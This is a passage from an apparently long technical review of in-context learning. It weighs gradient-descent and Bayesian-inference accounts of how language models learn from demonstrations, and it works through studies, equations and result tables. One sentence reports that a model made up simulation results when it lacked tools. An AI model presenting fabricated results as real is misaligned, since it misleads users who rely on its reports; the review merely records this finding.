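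The improvement suggests that a modified form of the hypothesis could fit better. Deutch and colleagues are cautious about the improvement, partly because their method produces much larger gradients, which could affect the scores for unrelated reasons. The cosine similarities are also still low, when they should be close to 1 if demonstrations did the same thing as this procedure.

### Real weights and the order of demonstrations

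In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) tested both meanings of the hypothesis, mostly on LLaMA-7B. They first compared the model's weights with those that von Oswald and colleagues constructed by hand. In that construction, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only pick out the input part of each token, so with vectors of LLaMA's size, more than 99.99% of the entries in these matrices would be zero. LLaMA's actual matrices have far fewer entries near zero.

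This is fairly weak evidence, because the number of zeros in a matrix depends on the coordinates used to write it. A network that stored the same information along rotated directions could do the same computation with hardly any zeros. Shen and colleagues also found that GPT-J's weights kept changing late in training while its few-shot accuracy stayed about the same. They argue that the ability therefore can't depend on one exact set of weights. That is probably right, but many sets of weights can carry out the same algorithm.

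A more useful objection is that the construction sets its step size by dividing by the number of examples, and that number is built into its weights. A language model has to handle prompts of any length, and the construction provides no way to do this.

Their main argument, introduced in the first section, is that shuffling the demonstrations can change a language model's answer but not the result of plain gradient descent. Shen and colleagues put eight news-classification demonstrations in ten different orders and measured how much LLaMA-7B's output probabilities varied. They also fine-tuned the model on the same ten orders, using plain gradient descent and two common variants, SGD and Adam, which order can affect because they process the examples in small batches. The probabilities varied much more when the examples were given as demonstrations than when the model was fine-tuned on them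 with any of the three methods. The pattern was the same for Qwen-7B and GPT-J.

The prompted model's sensitivity to the order of examples, like Gao and Gao's results with reordered prompts, rules out plain gradient descent on the whole set of examples. It is weaker evidence against Dai and colleagues' account, because they trained on one example at a time. Deutch and colleagues make this point and say that sequential training easily removes the discrepancy. Shen and colleagues' results for SGD and Adam partly answer this point, but they trained for up to 200 passes through the examples and checked the models every 20 passes. The trained models became less sensitive to order as training went on, so a single pass might have come closer to the prompted model's behaviour.

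The architecture of language models can also make them sensitive to order, because each token can attend only to earlier ones. If every layer took a gradient step, the last demonstration could be corrected using all the others, while the first could use only itself, so the result would depend on the order from the second layer on.

Shen and colleagues then compared the models' outputs directly. They used four datasets and up to eight demonstrations, and fine-tuned either the whole model or only $W_V$ in a single middle or late layer, as a guess at where a smaller implicit model might be. Demonstrations usually gave better accuracy than fine-tuning, and the gap grew as they added examples. Fine-tuning needed far more data to do well:

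| Dataset | Fine-tuned on 8 examples | Fine-tuned on 512 examples |
|---|---|---|
| News topics (AGNews) | 42% | 69% |
| Inference (CB) | 39% | 72% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 49% | 75% |
| Inference (RTE) | 36% | 65% |

They also compared the ten most likely next tokens under each method. Two orderings of the same demonstrations shared more of these tokens than a prompted model and a fine-tuned model did. But most pairs of fine-tuned models that differed in learning rate and length of training also shared few tokens. A small overlap therefore can't show that demonstrations do something other than gradient descent, since two runs of gradient descent on the same examples can overlap just as little.

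The accuracy results are stronger evidence, at least against the claim that giving a model demonstrations is equivalent to fine-tuning the whole model on them. They are much weaker evidence against the idea that gradient descent trains a small model inside the activations. That model's weights needn't match any matrix in the transformer, and Shen and colleagues note that they couldn't search all subsets of parameters.

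The October 2026 preprint *When Thoughts Become Memory* compares context with fine-tuning in terms of information. It argues that both the gradient-descent and the Bayesian accounts describe simplified models and provide no quantity for deciding when to move information from the context into the weights. It proves an upper limit on what fine-tuning can add for material that fits in the context window. It also reports that fine-tuning has an advantage of at least 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token in GPT-2, which it attributes to repairing the model's prior expectations. Changing the weights therefore seems to achieve something that context alone does not, at least in that model.

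### An exact weight change in the MLP

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, don't need attention to be linear, because they put the weight change in the MLP that follows it. Let $a$ be the attention output at the query's last token when the model reads the query alone, and $a'$ the output when the demonstrations come first. The MLP begins by multiplying its input by a matrix $W$, which gives $Wa'$ when the demonstrations are there. The aim is to get the same result from $a$ by adding some matrix $M$ to $W$:

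$$(W+M)\,a=Wa'\qquad\text{or}\qquad Ma=W(a'-a)$$

Many matrices satisfy this. The one with the smallest sum of squared entries is

$$M=\frac{W(a'-a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

Multiplying by $a$ confirms this. As long as $a$ isn't zero, the fraction cancels because $a^\top a=\lVert a\rVert^2$, which leaves $W(a'-a)$. The rest of the MLP then receives exactly the same input as before.

Here is an example with two dimensions:

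$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad a=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad a'=\begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}$$

With the demonstrations, the MLP computes $Wa'=(2,4)$. The difference $a'-a$ is $(-1,2)$, so $W(a'-a)=(-2,1)$, and $\lVert a\rVert^2=5$. This gives

$$M=\frac15\begin{pmatrix}-2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.8&-0.4\\0.4&0.2\end{pmatrix},\qquad (W+M)\,a=\begin{pmatrix}1.2&-0.4\\1.4&1.2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\4\end{pmatrix}$$

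The second row of $M$ is −0.5 times the first, so $M$ has rank one. It maps inputs at right angles to $a$, such as $(1,-2)$, to zero.

In a real transformer, the attention output also bypasses the MLP through the residual stream. A second correction accounts for this by adding $a'-a$ to the MLP's output as a bias. Dherin and colleagues liken this bias to function vectors and task vectors. With both corrections in every layer, a 10-layer transformer run without the demonstrations matched the original model run with them to within about one part in a million.

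### What the identity leaves open

The identity is exact, but it holds for every context. Some weight change reproduces the effect of the text before the query, whether that text is a set of good demonstrations, a set with wrong labels, or an unrelated recipe. The identity also holds for a network with random weights, as Dherin and colleagues note, and for the circuit that Gao and Gao traced, which looks up labels and shows no gradient-like step. So we can't use it to tell whether a model learns from its demonstrations.

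The formula also does not explain where the change comes from. Computing $M$ requires $a'$, which can only come from running the model's attention over the demonstrations. So whatever the model computes from them is already in $a'$ before the formula is applied.

The change also differs for every query, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all queries. Suppose a second query gives an attention output of $(1,0)$ alone and $(1,1)$ with the same demonstrations. The MLP should then compute $W(1,1)=(2,2)$, but the matrix $W+M$ from the example gives $(1.2,1.4)$, so the second query needs its own $M$.

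Dherin and colleagues go on to describe a form of gradient descent. They add the context one token at a time, which produces a sequence of weight matrices $W_0, W_1, W_2,\dots$, and show that each step has the form

$$W_{i+1}=W_i-h\,\nabla L_i(W_i)$$

with a step size of $h=1/\lVert a\rVert^2$ and a loss $L_i$ that is linear in the weights. But any sequence of numbers can be written this way. If a weight goes from 1 to 3 and then to −2, the first step is a gradient step of size 1 on the loss $-2w$, and the second is one on the loss $5w$. The loss changes at every step, and a linear loss has no minimum to reach unless it is constant. Dherin and colleagues concede in a remark that the gradient form is "an algebraic consequence" of adding up updates. In their view, the substance is in the gradient itself, which measures how much each new token changes the attention output.

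To connect this to actual learning, they show that with linear attention and suitable weights, the formal gradient becomes the gradient of the squared error, which recovers the result of von Oswald and colleagues. They also report that in a transformer with softmax attention, the implicit changes and those from explicit fine-tuning reduced the error at similar rates and pointed in similar directions. This experiment does bear on whether the model minimises a useful loss, but like all the experiments in the paper, it used a transformer trained on linear regression.

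In another experiment, Dherin and colleagues replaced attention with a recurrent network, which reads the context one token at a time and keeps a running state. The identity still held. As the context grew, the weight changes converged in the attention model but stayed erratic in the recurrent one, and they offer this as a reason why recurrent networks learn less well in context. If they are right, something in the attention layer must make the changes converge. That is in tension with their suggestion that in-context learning is less about the internals of attention than about how ordinary networks turn a change in input into a change in weights.

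They also tried to find one weight change that works for all queries. For a given context, they computed the exact change for up to 100 queries and fitted a single matrix to all of them. In a one-layer transformer trained on regression, this matrix also came close to reproducing the context's effect on new queries. The same finding in a language model would be a much stronger result than the identity, because fine-tuning should also produce a single update that generalises to new queries.

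*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025), a follow-up with three of the same authors, extends the identity to blocks modelled on Google's Gemma. The MLP in these blocks multiplies two streams together, so the proof changes two input matrices and a further set of parameters. The proof also requires every component of one intermediate vector to be non-zero. The extension brings the algebra closer to current language models, but the theorem again holds for any context, so as evidence it has the same limits as the earlier result.

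### Training gradient steps to imitate a prompt

If demonstrations worked like fine-tuning, fine-tuning on a piece of text should have about the same effect as putting it in the prompt. In *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025) tested this prediction in Llama 3.2 1B and then tried to train the model so that the prediction would hold. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, the model answered 87.7% correctly with the passage in the prompt, but only 47.3% after one gradient step on the passage.

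The researchers then applied meta-learning, which trains a model to be easy to train. Each round has two stages:

1. Take one gradient step on the passage, starting from the current weights $\theta$, to get temporary weights $\theta'=\theta-\eta\nabla L(\text{passage})$.
2. Ask the question without the passage, and adjust $\theta$ so that the model with weights $\theta'$ gives the same answer probabilities as the original model gives with the passage in its prompt.

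The results were nearly the same when they used correct answers as the target instead. The table gives accuracy for that version on SQuAD and on predicting text from Wikipedia:

| | SQuAD | Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Passage in the prompt | 87.7% | 43.0% |
| One gradient step, ordinary model | 47.3% | 29.1% |
| One gradient step, after meta-learning | 58.6% | 37.2% |
| The same, with a low-rank gradient step | 72.0% | 38.3% |

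The method in the last row restricts the gradient step to a low-rank matrix, which evidently helped a lot on SQuAD. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the restriction prevents overfitting. They also found that a rank-one change to the starting weights was enough to get the benefit of meta-learning (59.4% on SQuAD). This change makes the model easier to train in general and doesn't store any particular passage, so it doesn't confirm Dherin and colleagues' rank-one formula.

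Meta-learning on Wikipedia text raised accuracy on SQuAD by less than a percentage point. After updates on 16 passages, the model trained to absorb one passage at a time did worse than the ordinary model, scoring 39.6% against 42.6%.

A gradient step can reproduce part of a prompt's effect, but an ordinary pretrained model must first be trained for this, separately for each kind of task. This is evidence against a general equivalence between reading a text and fine-tuning on it. It is less direct evidence about few-shot prompts, because Zhang and colleagues used passages and single facts rather than demonstrations, and tested only one small model with a single gradient step of fixed size.

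## In-context learning as Bayesian inference

In the text a model trains on, a biography stays with one person and a recipe with one dish, so a model that infers what kind of document it is reading can predict the rest better. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that few-shot prompts work through the same inference.

They call the hidden property that a document keeps throughout its latent concept. Biographies, for example, tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A prompt that lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" before "Marie Curie was" doesn't read like a biography, but each line fits the biography concept. A model that infers this concept should continue with "Polish". In symbols, with $\theta$ for the concept and $y$ for the answer,

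$$p(y\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_\theta p(y\mid\theta,\text{prompt})\;p(\theta\mid\text{prompt})$$

The last factor is the posterior, the probability of each concept after reading the prompt. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to the concept's prior probability times the probability that the concept would produce this prompt. The prediction is an average over concepts, weighted by the posterior. As the posterior concentrates on one concept, the model in effect selects a task.

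### A worked example with flipped labels

Suppose that a model considers two hypotheses about a sentiment prompt. Under the first, the labels have their usual meanings, and under the second, someone has flipped them. The prior odds are 1 to 9 for "flipped". Each hypothesis allows for some noise, so a demonstration with a reversed label has a probability of 90% under "flipped" and 10% under "usual". Each such demonstration then multiplies the odds by nine:

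| Flipped demonstrations | Odds for "flipped" | Probability of "flipped" | Probability of a reversed label for the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% | 18% |
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 82% |
| 3 | 81 to 1 | 98.8% | 89% |

The last column averages over the two hypotheses. After two demonstrations, it is $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$.

Each flipped demonstration adds 2.2 nats to the log-odds, and each normally labelled one subtracts the same amount. This matches the broad pattern in the flipped-label experiments, where random labels mostly cancel out and consistently flipped ones can overturn the prior. If a model's prior odds are 1 to 729, three flipped demonstrations would raise the probability to 50%, and four would raise it to 90%.

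### When the posterior finds the right concept

Xie and colleagues proved that the posterior can select the right concept even though prompts look unlike pretraining text. They model a document with a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state changes from token to token and determines which tokens are likely. The concept sets the probabilities of moving between states. The theorem makes four main assumptions:

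- The language model has learned the pretraining distribution exactly.
- The prompt's concept is one of those in pretraining, and it gives every transition between states some probability.
- The separator between examples, such as a line break, isn't much more likely under one concept than another.
- Examples start in roughly the way that text after a separator starts in pretraining.

The difficulty is at the joins. In a biography, "German" is very unlikely to lead to "Mahatma Gandhi", so each join can give misleading evidence about the concept. The theorem requires the evidence inside an example to outweigh this. For every wrong concept $\theta$ and the right one $\theta^*$,

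$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\|\theta)\;>\;\epsilon_{\text{start}}+\epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of tokens in an example, and $\mathrm{KL}_j$ is the average evidence, in nats, that token $j$ gives for the right concept over the wrong one. The right-hand side is an upper bound on the misleading evidence from the start of the example and the separator. If each example supplies 1.5 nats for the right concept and the misleading evidence is at most 0.5 nats, the net evidence favors the right concept by at least one nat per example on average. After ten examples, the wrong concept's weight relative to the right one is typically below 0.00005. As the number of examples grows, the model's top answer becomes the best possible one for the task.

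The sum covers every token in the example, so inputs count as evidence along with labels. This may partly explain why Min and colleagues found that sentences from an unrelated corpus often did more harm than random labels. If some concepts are too similar to satisfy the condition, the model may keep making avoidable errors, but Xie and colleagues proved that the upper bound on these errors shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/k$. Concepts that are hard to tell apart also tend to lead to similar answers.

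Later theorems relax some of these assumptions. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes one that limits the error to $\log(N)/\tau$ for a mixture of $N$ components and a context of length $\tau$. The $\log N$ can be interpreted as roughly the evidence, in nats, that a task with a prior probability of $1/N$ needs to become as probable as all the others combined. Squaring the number of candidate tasks therefore only doubles the evidence required.

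### Synthetic documents

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues generated about 1,000 documents from five concepts, totaling 10 million tokens. They trained small transformers and LSTMs (an older kind of recurrent network) on this text, then gave them prompts with up to 64 examples, each 3 to 10 tokens long. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples, as the theory predicts.

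Three changes made in-context learning fail. A model trained on only one concept didn't improve with more examples. Neither did one trained on random transitions, although its training data included every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. The model also couldn't learn from prompts drawn from five new concepts. So in this setting, in-context learning requires a mixture of concepts in pretraining, and the model selects among those concepts.

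The theory does not explain some other results. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 ten-token examples, accuracy was 60% for a 4-layer transformer, 81% for 12 layers, 85% for 16 layers and 96% for an LSTM. The two larger transformers had the same loss on held-out documents, so a theory based only on how well a model fits its pretraining text can't explain their difference in accuracy. Reordering the same four examples also changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

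The failure on new concepts suggests that the theory, taken literally, describes task recognition. It can explain foo/bar prompts only if pretraining contained a broader concept, such as "a text that uses arbitrary labels consistently". That is plausible, because ordinary text defines codes and abbreviations. But allowing such broad concepts makes the hypothesis harder to test, since nobody has a list of the concepts in a real training corpus.

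### The no-drift test

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) avoids this problem with a test that doesn't require knowing the prior. The test uses exchangeable data, which is data whose order carries no information, such as flips of one coin.

Suppose that a Bayesian starts out considering every bias of the coin equally likely, then sees two heads and one tail. The predicted probability of heads is $(2+1)/(3+2)=0.6$. If the next flip is heads, the prediction rises to $4/6\approx0.67$, and if it is tails, it falls to $3/6=0.5$. The average of these, weighted by how likely each flip is, is $0.6\times0.67+0.4\times0.5=0.6$. Imagining the next flip can't change the prediction on average, because it adds no information. This is the martingale property:

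$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid z_{1:n})=p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid z_{1:n})$$

The forecast for the next observation, $Z_{n+1}$, must equal the forecast for any later observation. If a language model's predictions drift as it generates its own coin flips, it is updating on its own output as if that were new data.

Falck and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They showed each model a set of observations, had it generate many continuations, and checked whether the drift in those continuations stayed within the range expected from a Bayesian reference model.

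| Data | Observed | Generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 50 | 25 | Mostly within range, except GPT-4 |
| Coin flips | 50 | 100 | More frequent violations |
| Numbers from a bell curve | 100 | 50 | Clear violations in all models except GPT-3.5 |
| Symptoms and diagnoses, as text | 80 | 40 | Violations in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

They also measured uncertainty by how much the generated continuations varied. Under Bayesian inference, this variation should shrink at a known rate as the model sees more flips. It shrank too slowly in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, and at closer to the Bayesian rate in Mistral-7B and the larger GPT-3.

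Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. The long continuations are weaker evidence than the short ones because small slips accumulate. They note that a model with a 1% chance of departing from the pattern at each step will do so at least once in 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step ones. The violations for numbers drawn from a bell curve are harder to dismiss. But generating random numbers is an unusual task, and Falck and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may have done worse than GPT-3 on coin flips because of their instruction tuning.

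The test also addresses a narrower claim than Xie and colleagues make. Token order matters in a mixture of hidden Markov models, so even exact Bayesian inference over that mixture needn't satisfy the martingale property. A violation shows that the model doesn't treat the flips as exchangeable, but the model could still be doing Bayesian inference with a prior that gives some weight to sequences with trends or patterns.

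### Coin flips and fading memory

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* by looking at the updates themselves. They tested open models such as Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and read the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" directly instead of sampling.

All the models started with a bias toward heads. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt had little effect on base models, which still gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80%. Example flips worked much better. Three flips brought the predictions noticeably closer to the coin's true bias, though some gap remained even after 100. Larger Pythia models were no better at this than smaller ones.

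They then used a coin that changed halfway, with 75% heads for the first 50 flips and 25% for the next 50. An ordinary Bayesian update for a fixed coin keeps a count of heads, $h$, and of tails, $t$, and predicts heads with probability $h/(h+t)$. The models reacted to the change faster than this. A version that shrinks both counts before adding each new flip fitted them better, in some cases almost perfectly:

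$$h\leftarrow\gamma h+[\text{heads}],\qquad t\leftarrow\gamma t+[\text{tails}]$$

The brackets equal 1 if the flip had that result and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma=1$, every flip counts equally, and with $\gamma=0.98$, the counts never reflect more than about 50 flips' worth of evidence.

Discounting makes predictions depend on the order of the observations. With $h=t=1$ at the start and a strong discount of $\gamma=0.5$, the predicted probability of heads is 0.375 after heads then tails, but 0.625 after tails then heads. Ordinary Bayesian updating gives 0.5 in both cases.

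Yet a discounted learner still passes the no-drift test. If $m=h/(h+t)$ is its current prediction, its average prediction after one more flip is

$$\frac{\gamma h+m}{\gamma(h+t)+1}=m$$

because $h=m(h+t)$. So the absence of drift doesn't establish that a model ignores order, and discounting alone can't explain the drift that Falck and colleagues found. It could help to explain why uncertainty shrank too slowly in some models, since a learner that forgets old flips never becomes as certain as the data allow.

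Discounting older flips can be consistent with Bayesian inference. Someone who thinks a coin's bias may change should give recent flips more weight, and in this experiment the bias did change. Gupta and colleagues claim that the models' predictions behave as if the models were Bayesian, but say explicitly that they don't claim the models are Bayesian internally. They attribute most of the remaining error to poor priors rather than faulty updates.

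### What order sensitivity costs

Language models often change their answer when the demonstrations change places, which an exact Bayesian would never do with exchangeable data. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept this but argue that the size of the effect matters more than its existence. They measure it in extra log loss compared with the Bayesian prediction. The average loss from using one ordering splits exactly into two parts:

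$$\underbrace{\mathbb E_g\,\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q^g)}_{\text{one ordering}}=\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\bar q)}_{\text{average over orderings}}+\;J$$

Here $b$ is the Bayesian prediction, $q^g$ is the model's prediction for ordering $g$, $\bar q$ is the average of $q^g$ over orderings, and $J$ is the loss added by order sensitivity, which can't be negative. Suppose the Bayesian prediction for heads is 50%, while the model predicts 40% for half of the orderings and 60% for the other half. The model's average prediction matches the Bayesian prediction, so the first part is zero, and $J$ is about 0.03 bits per flip.

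After 256 coin flips, the log loss of Qwen2.5-7B's prediction was 0.020 bits higher than that of the Bayesian prediction, and Qwen2.5-14B's was 0.011 bits higher. With four possible symbols instead of two, the differences were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. Chlon and colleagues mixed in 1% of a uniform distribution to avoid extreme penalties. They also gave the 7-billion-parameter model pairs of numbers related by a noisy linear rule and scored its prediction of the next digit. The excess loss fell from 0.39 bits with 25 pairs to 0.13 bits with 100.

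These losses are small on average, but a small loss in bits can correspond to a noticeable error. For a fair coin, a loss of 0.02 bits means the prediction is off by about 8 percentage points. A user who enters one prompt also gets the prediction for only one ordering, and would have to run the model many times with different orderings to get the averaged predictor's good behaviour.

A comparison with a simpler predictor is better evidence for the Bayesian account specifically. A predictor that uses only observed frequencies assigns zero probability to any symbol it hasn't seen, while a Bayesian predictor assigns it some probability. Chlon and colleagues found that the models were closer to the Bayesian prediction, especially when the prompt contained few examples. With many examples, the two predictions converge, so the comparison can't distinguish between them.

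### Beliefs that settle down

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the no-drift test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same CommonsenseQA question repeatedly and measured the probability of each option before every answer. On average, the probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. Adding five answers from separate runs to the prompt beforehand removed most of the drift. Fine-tuning the model with a penalty for drifting also reduced it, without lowering accuracy.

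Kim and colleagues note that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it. A model can also produce a stable average without any inference about the question. If it chooses each option in proportion to how often it has already chosen it, it satisfies the property exactly, because this is the coin update with $\gamma=1$. A model's predictions could therefore be coherent because it copies its own earlier answers. The experiment involves no demonstrations with new information, so it provides little evidence about how a model learns a task from a prompt.

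### Asking models to state their beliefs

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked models for probabilities and checked the answers for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss to anyone who accepts the stated probabilities as fair prices. For example, if a model gives 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes that can't both happen, someone who bets on both at those prices pays 1.1 for a return of at most 1. When each question came in a separate conversation, almost every combination of model and probability rule produced Dutch books in more than half of the scenarios. When the questions came in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B.

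They then tested updating in a fictional world with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt gave the prior, the likelihoods and the results so far, and the model had to state the posterior. Without a reasoning mode, all five open models strayed substantially from Bayes' rule within a few experiments. They ended up assigning the right class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments. With reasoning on, the newer models came close to the exact posterior. In a harder version that requires numerical simulation, Gemini-2.5-Pro made up simulation results when it had no tools, but matched the ideal agent once it could run Python.

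The results show that reasoning models can apply Bayes' rule as an explicit, step-by-step calculation, but this isn't evidence of implicit inference in a single pass through the network. Failure without reasoning is also at most weak evidence against the implicit account, because working out a new likelihood from stated parameters and writing down eight probabilities is very different from choosing the next label in a few-shot prompt.

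### Fitting the learning curve

The Bayesian account also predicts how the probability changes as demonstrations accumulate. In the flipped-label example, the log-odds rise linearly with the number of demonstrations, so the probability follows an S-shaped curve. The prior determines where the curve starts, and the evidence per demonstration determines how steep it is. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) develops curves of this general kind.

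*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* extends the idea to activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal state to push it toward some behaviour. If steering changes the model's starting belief and $N$ demonstrations supply evidence, their effects should add up on the log-odds scale. A simple curve with this property is

$$\text{log-odds}=b+a\,m+c\,N^{1-\alpha}$$

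where $b$ comes from the prior and $m$ is the strength of the steering. Take $b=-2.2$ and $c=2.2$, as in the flipped-label example. With $\alpha=0$, one demonstration gives 50% and two give 90%. With $\alpha=0.5$, it takes four demonstrations to reach 90%, and a steering vector that adds 2.2 gives 50% with no demonstrations at all.

The study found S-shaped curves in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and steering shifted them as expected. It also tested a Qwen and a Gemma model. The fitted curves predicted the results for steering strengths left out of the fit, which is more convincing than a good fit to the data used for fitting. But the effects of steering and demonstrations could also add up without representing beliefs, because log-odds are a difference between logits and the residual stream is a sum. The exponent also departs from the simplest Bayesian model, in which independent demonstrations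 should each contribute the same amount, which requires $\alpha=0$.

An improvement rate is even weaker evidence about the mechanism. *A Theoretical Interpretation of In-Context Learning via Probabilistic Modeling* (Liu, Tang and Huang, 2026) assumes that a model picks the single set of parameters that best fits the demonstrations, with no prior and no averaging. It proves that the model's expected error falls in proportion to $1/n$. Standard Bayesian models improve at the same rate when $n$ is large.

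### Comparing with exact posteriors

When researchers choose the training distribution, they can calculate the correct posterior and compare it with the model's. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, call such set-ups Bayesian wind tunnels and design them so that memorising answers is impossible. Their tasks included ruling out hypotheses and tracking a hidden state that changes over time. Small transformers matched the exact posteriors to within 0.001 to 0.0001 bits, while MLPs of the same capacity had errors orders of magnitude larger. In Mamba, a state-space model, the internal states formed five clusters, one for each of the process's hidden states.

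This is strong evidence that attention can carry out accurate Bayesian inference and can learn to do so through training. The result is less surprising because training penalises log loss. If each training sequence comes from a randomly chosen task, the predictor with the lowest possible loss is exactly the posterior average over tasks. A network with enough capacity and training should approach that predictor, whatever its internal method. The errors that Chlon and colleagues reported in pretrained models, 0.01 to 0.04 bits, are at least ten times as large, but the tasks differ and those models weren't trained specifically for them.

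Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, looked for the posterior inside a larger model. In their task, the model sees which flights a user picked in earlier rounds and recommends one of three new flights. They compared three versions of Gemma-2 9B:

| Version | Agreement with the ideal Bayesian's recommendation |
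|---|---|
| Pretrained only | Near chance (33%) |
| Fine-tuned on the user's true choices | 69% |
| Fine-tuned on the ideal Bayesian's recommendations | 84% |

In both fine-tuned versions, simple classifiers could read beliefs about the user's preferences from the middle layers, starting around layers 15 to 25. The beliefs were more accurate in the version trained to imitate the Bayesian. Injecting a different prior into that version changed its recommendations, though no single layer or token carried the effect. Patching its beliefs into the other version improved that version's recommendations, but not to the same level. The recommendations therefore depend partly on these beliefs, and the two versions also differ in how they turn beliefs into a choice. These results show what fine-tuning can teach a model. The pretrained model scored near chance on this task, so Bayesian behaviour on coin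 flips doesn't extend to every task.

### What would count against the hypothesis

The Bayesian account doesn't specify heads, layers or vectors, so finding a particular circuit can't refute it directly. It can also fit almost any pattern of predictions if the prior and likelihood are chosen freely. For example, a strong prior can explain why a model is slow to follow flipped labels, and a prior that allows the task to change can explain why it favours recent demonstrations.

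The Bayesian hypothesis can be tested when the prior and the strength of the evidence are set independently of the result it is meant to explain. Suppose a model assigns a 10% probability to the labels being flipped before any demonstrations, and 50% after one flipped demonstration. If there are only two hypotheses, flipped and normal, and the demonstrations are equally informative, the probability must rise to 90% after a second flipped demonstration, or return to 10% if the second is normal. A model that stayed at 60% after two flipped demonstrations would contradict this version of the account. Adding a third hypothesis, such as "the labels are random", would introduce another testable prediction, that mixed labels should make the model less confident in either mapping.

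Evidence about circuits can also count against specific versions of the Bayesian account. For independent demonstrations, Bayes' rule requires the log-odds to grow in proportion to their number. But Gao and Gao found that in Qwen3-4B, the total attention that label-reading heads give to matching labels stays roughly fixed as matches are added. These heads therefore seem to output something closer to the average of the evidence than to its sum. Unless later layers compensate, this would make the model underconfident on long prompts compared with an exact Bayesian, which may partly explain why extra demonstrations have less and less effect.

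## How the mechanisms arise during training

Training penalises a model for wrong predictions, regardless of how it makes them. A model that could answer from memory or from examples in its context may learn to rely on either. Experiments with small transformers show which kinds of training data favour using the context, and why some models learn to use it and later stop.

### Repeated items and rare classes

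In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained 12-layer transformers on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. A training sequence had eight drawings, each followed by its label, and then a ninth drawing whose label the model had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise the labels. In "bursty" sequences, it could also copy the label from the context, because three of the eight drawings showed the same character as the ninth. Another three showed a second character, so that the model couldn't just pick the most common label.

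Two tests separated the strategies. In the first, the context contained two characters the model had never seen, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random, so only the context could help. In the second, the query's character had its usual label but didn't appear in the context, so the model had to rely on memory.

As the share of bursty sequences rose, the models got better at the first test and worse at the second. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, and adding rotated and flipped copies to reach 12,800 strengthened it. In-context learning needed both burstiness and many characters. It also improved when a character had several possible labels, with one chosen for each sequence, and when the drawings of a character varied more. Both changes make it harder to learn a fixed link between drawing and label, but the models can still copy the label from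 the context.

Language models both recall facts and learn from examples. Chan and colleagues got both abilities in one model by making some characters much more common than others. They gave the character of rank $r$ a probability proportional to $1/r^{\alpha}$, a Zipfian distribution. With $\alpha=1$ and 12,800 characters, the ten most common make up about 29% of the draws. The model memorised the common characters and used the context for new ones. With no skew it learned only from context, and with much more skew it lost that ability. Word frequencies in natural languages have an $\alpha$ of about 1, although the best value for producing both abilities may depend on the training set-up.

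### A threshold in the number of tasks

A model can also memorise whole tasks. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression. They drew $M$ weight vectors once and reused them throughout training, whereas the earlier experiments drew a new vector for every prompt. Inputs had eight dimensions, and each prompt had up to 16 noisy examples.

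They compared the transformer with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor averages the $M$ training vectors $w^{(i)}$ with weights

$$p_i\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\big(y_j-w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. This is exact Bayesian inference over the training tasks and gives the lowest possible training loss. The other predictor is ridge regression, which is the best choice when the weight vector could be anything. Suppose the training tasks have weights of 1 and 3, and a new task has a weight of 2.5. More examples take the memorising predictor towards 3 and ridge regression towards 2.5.

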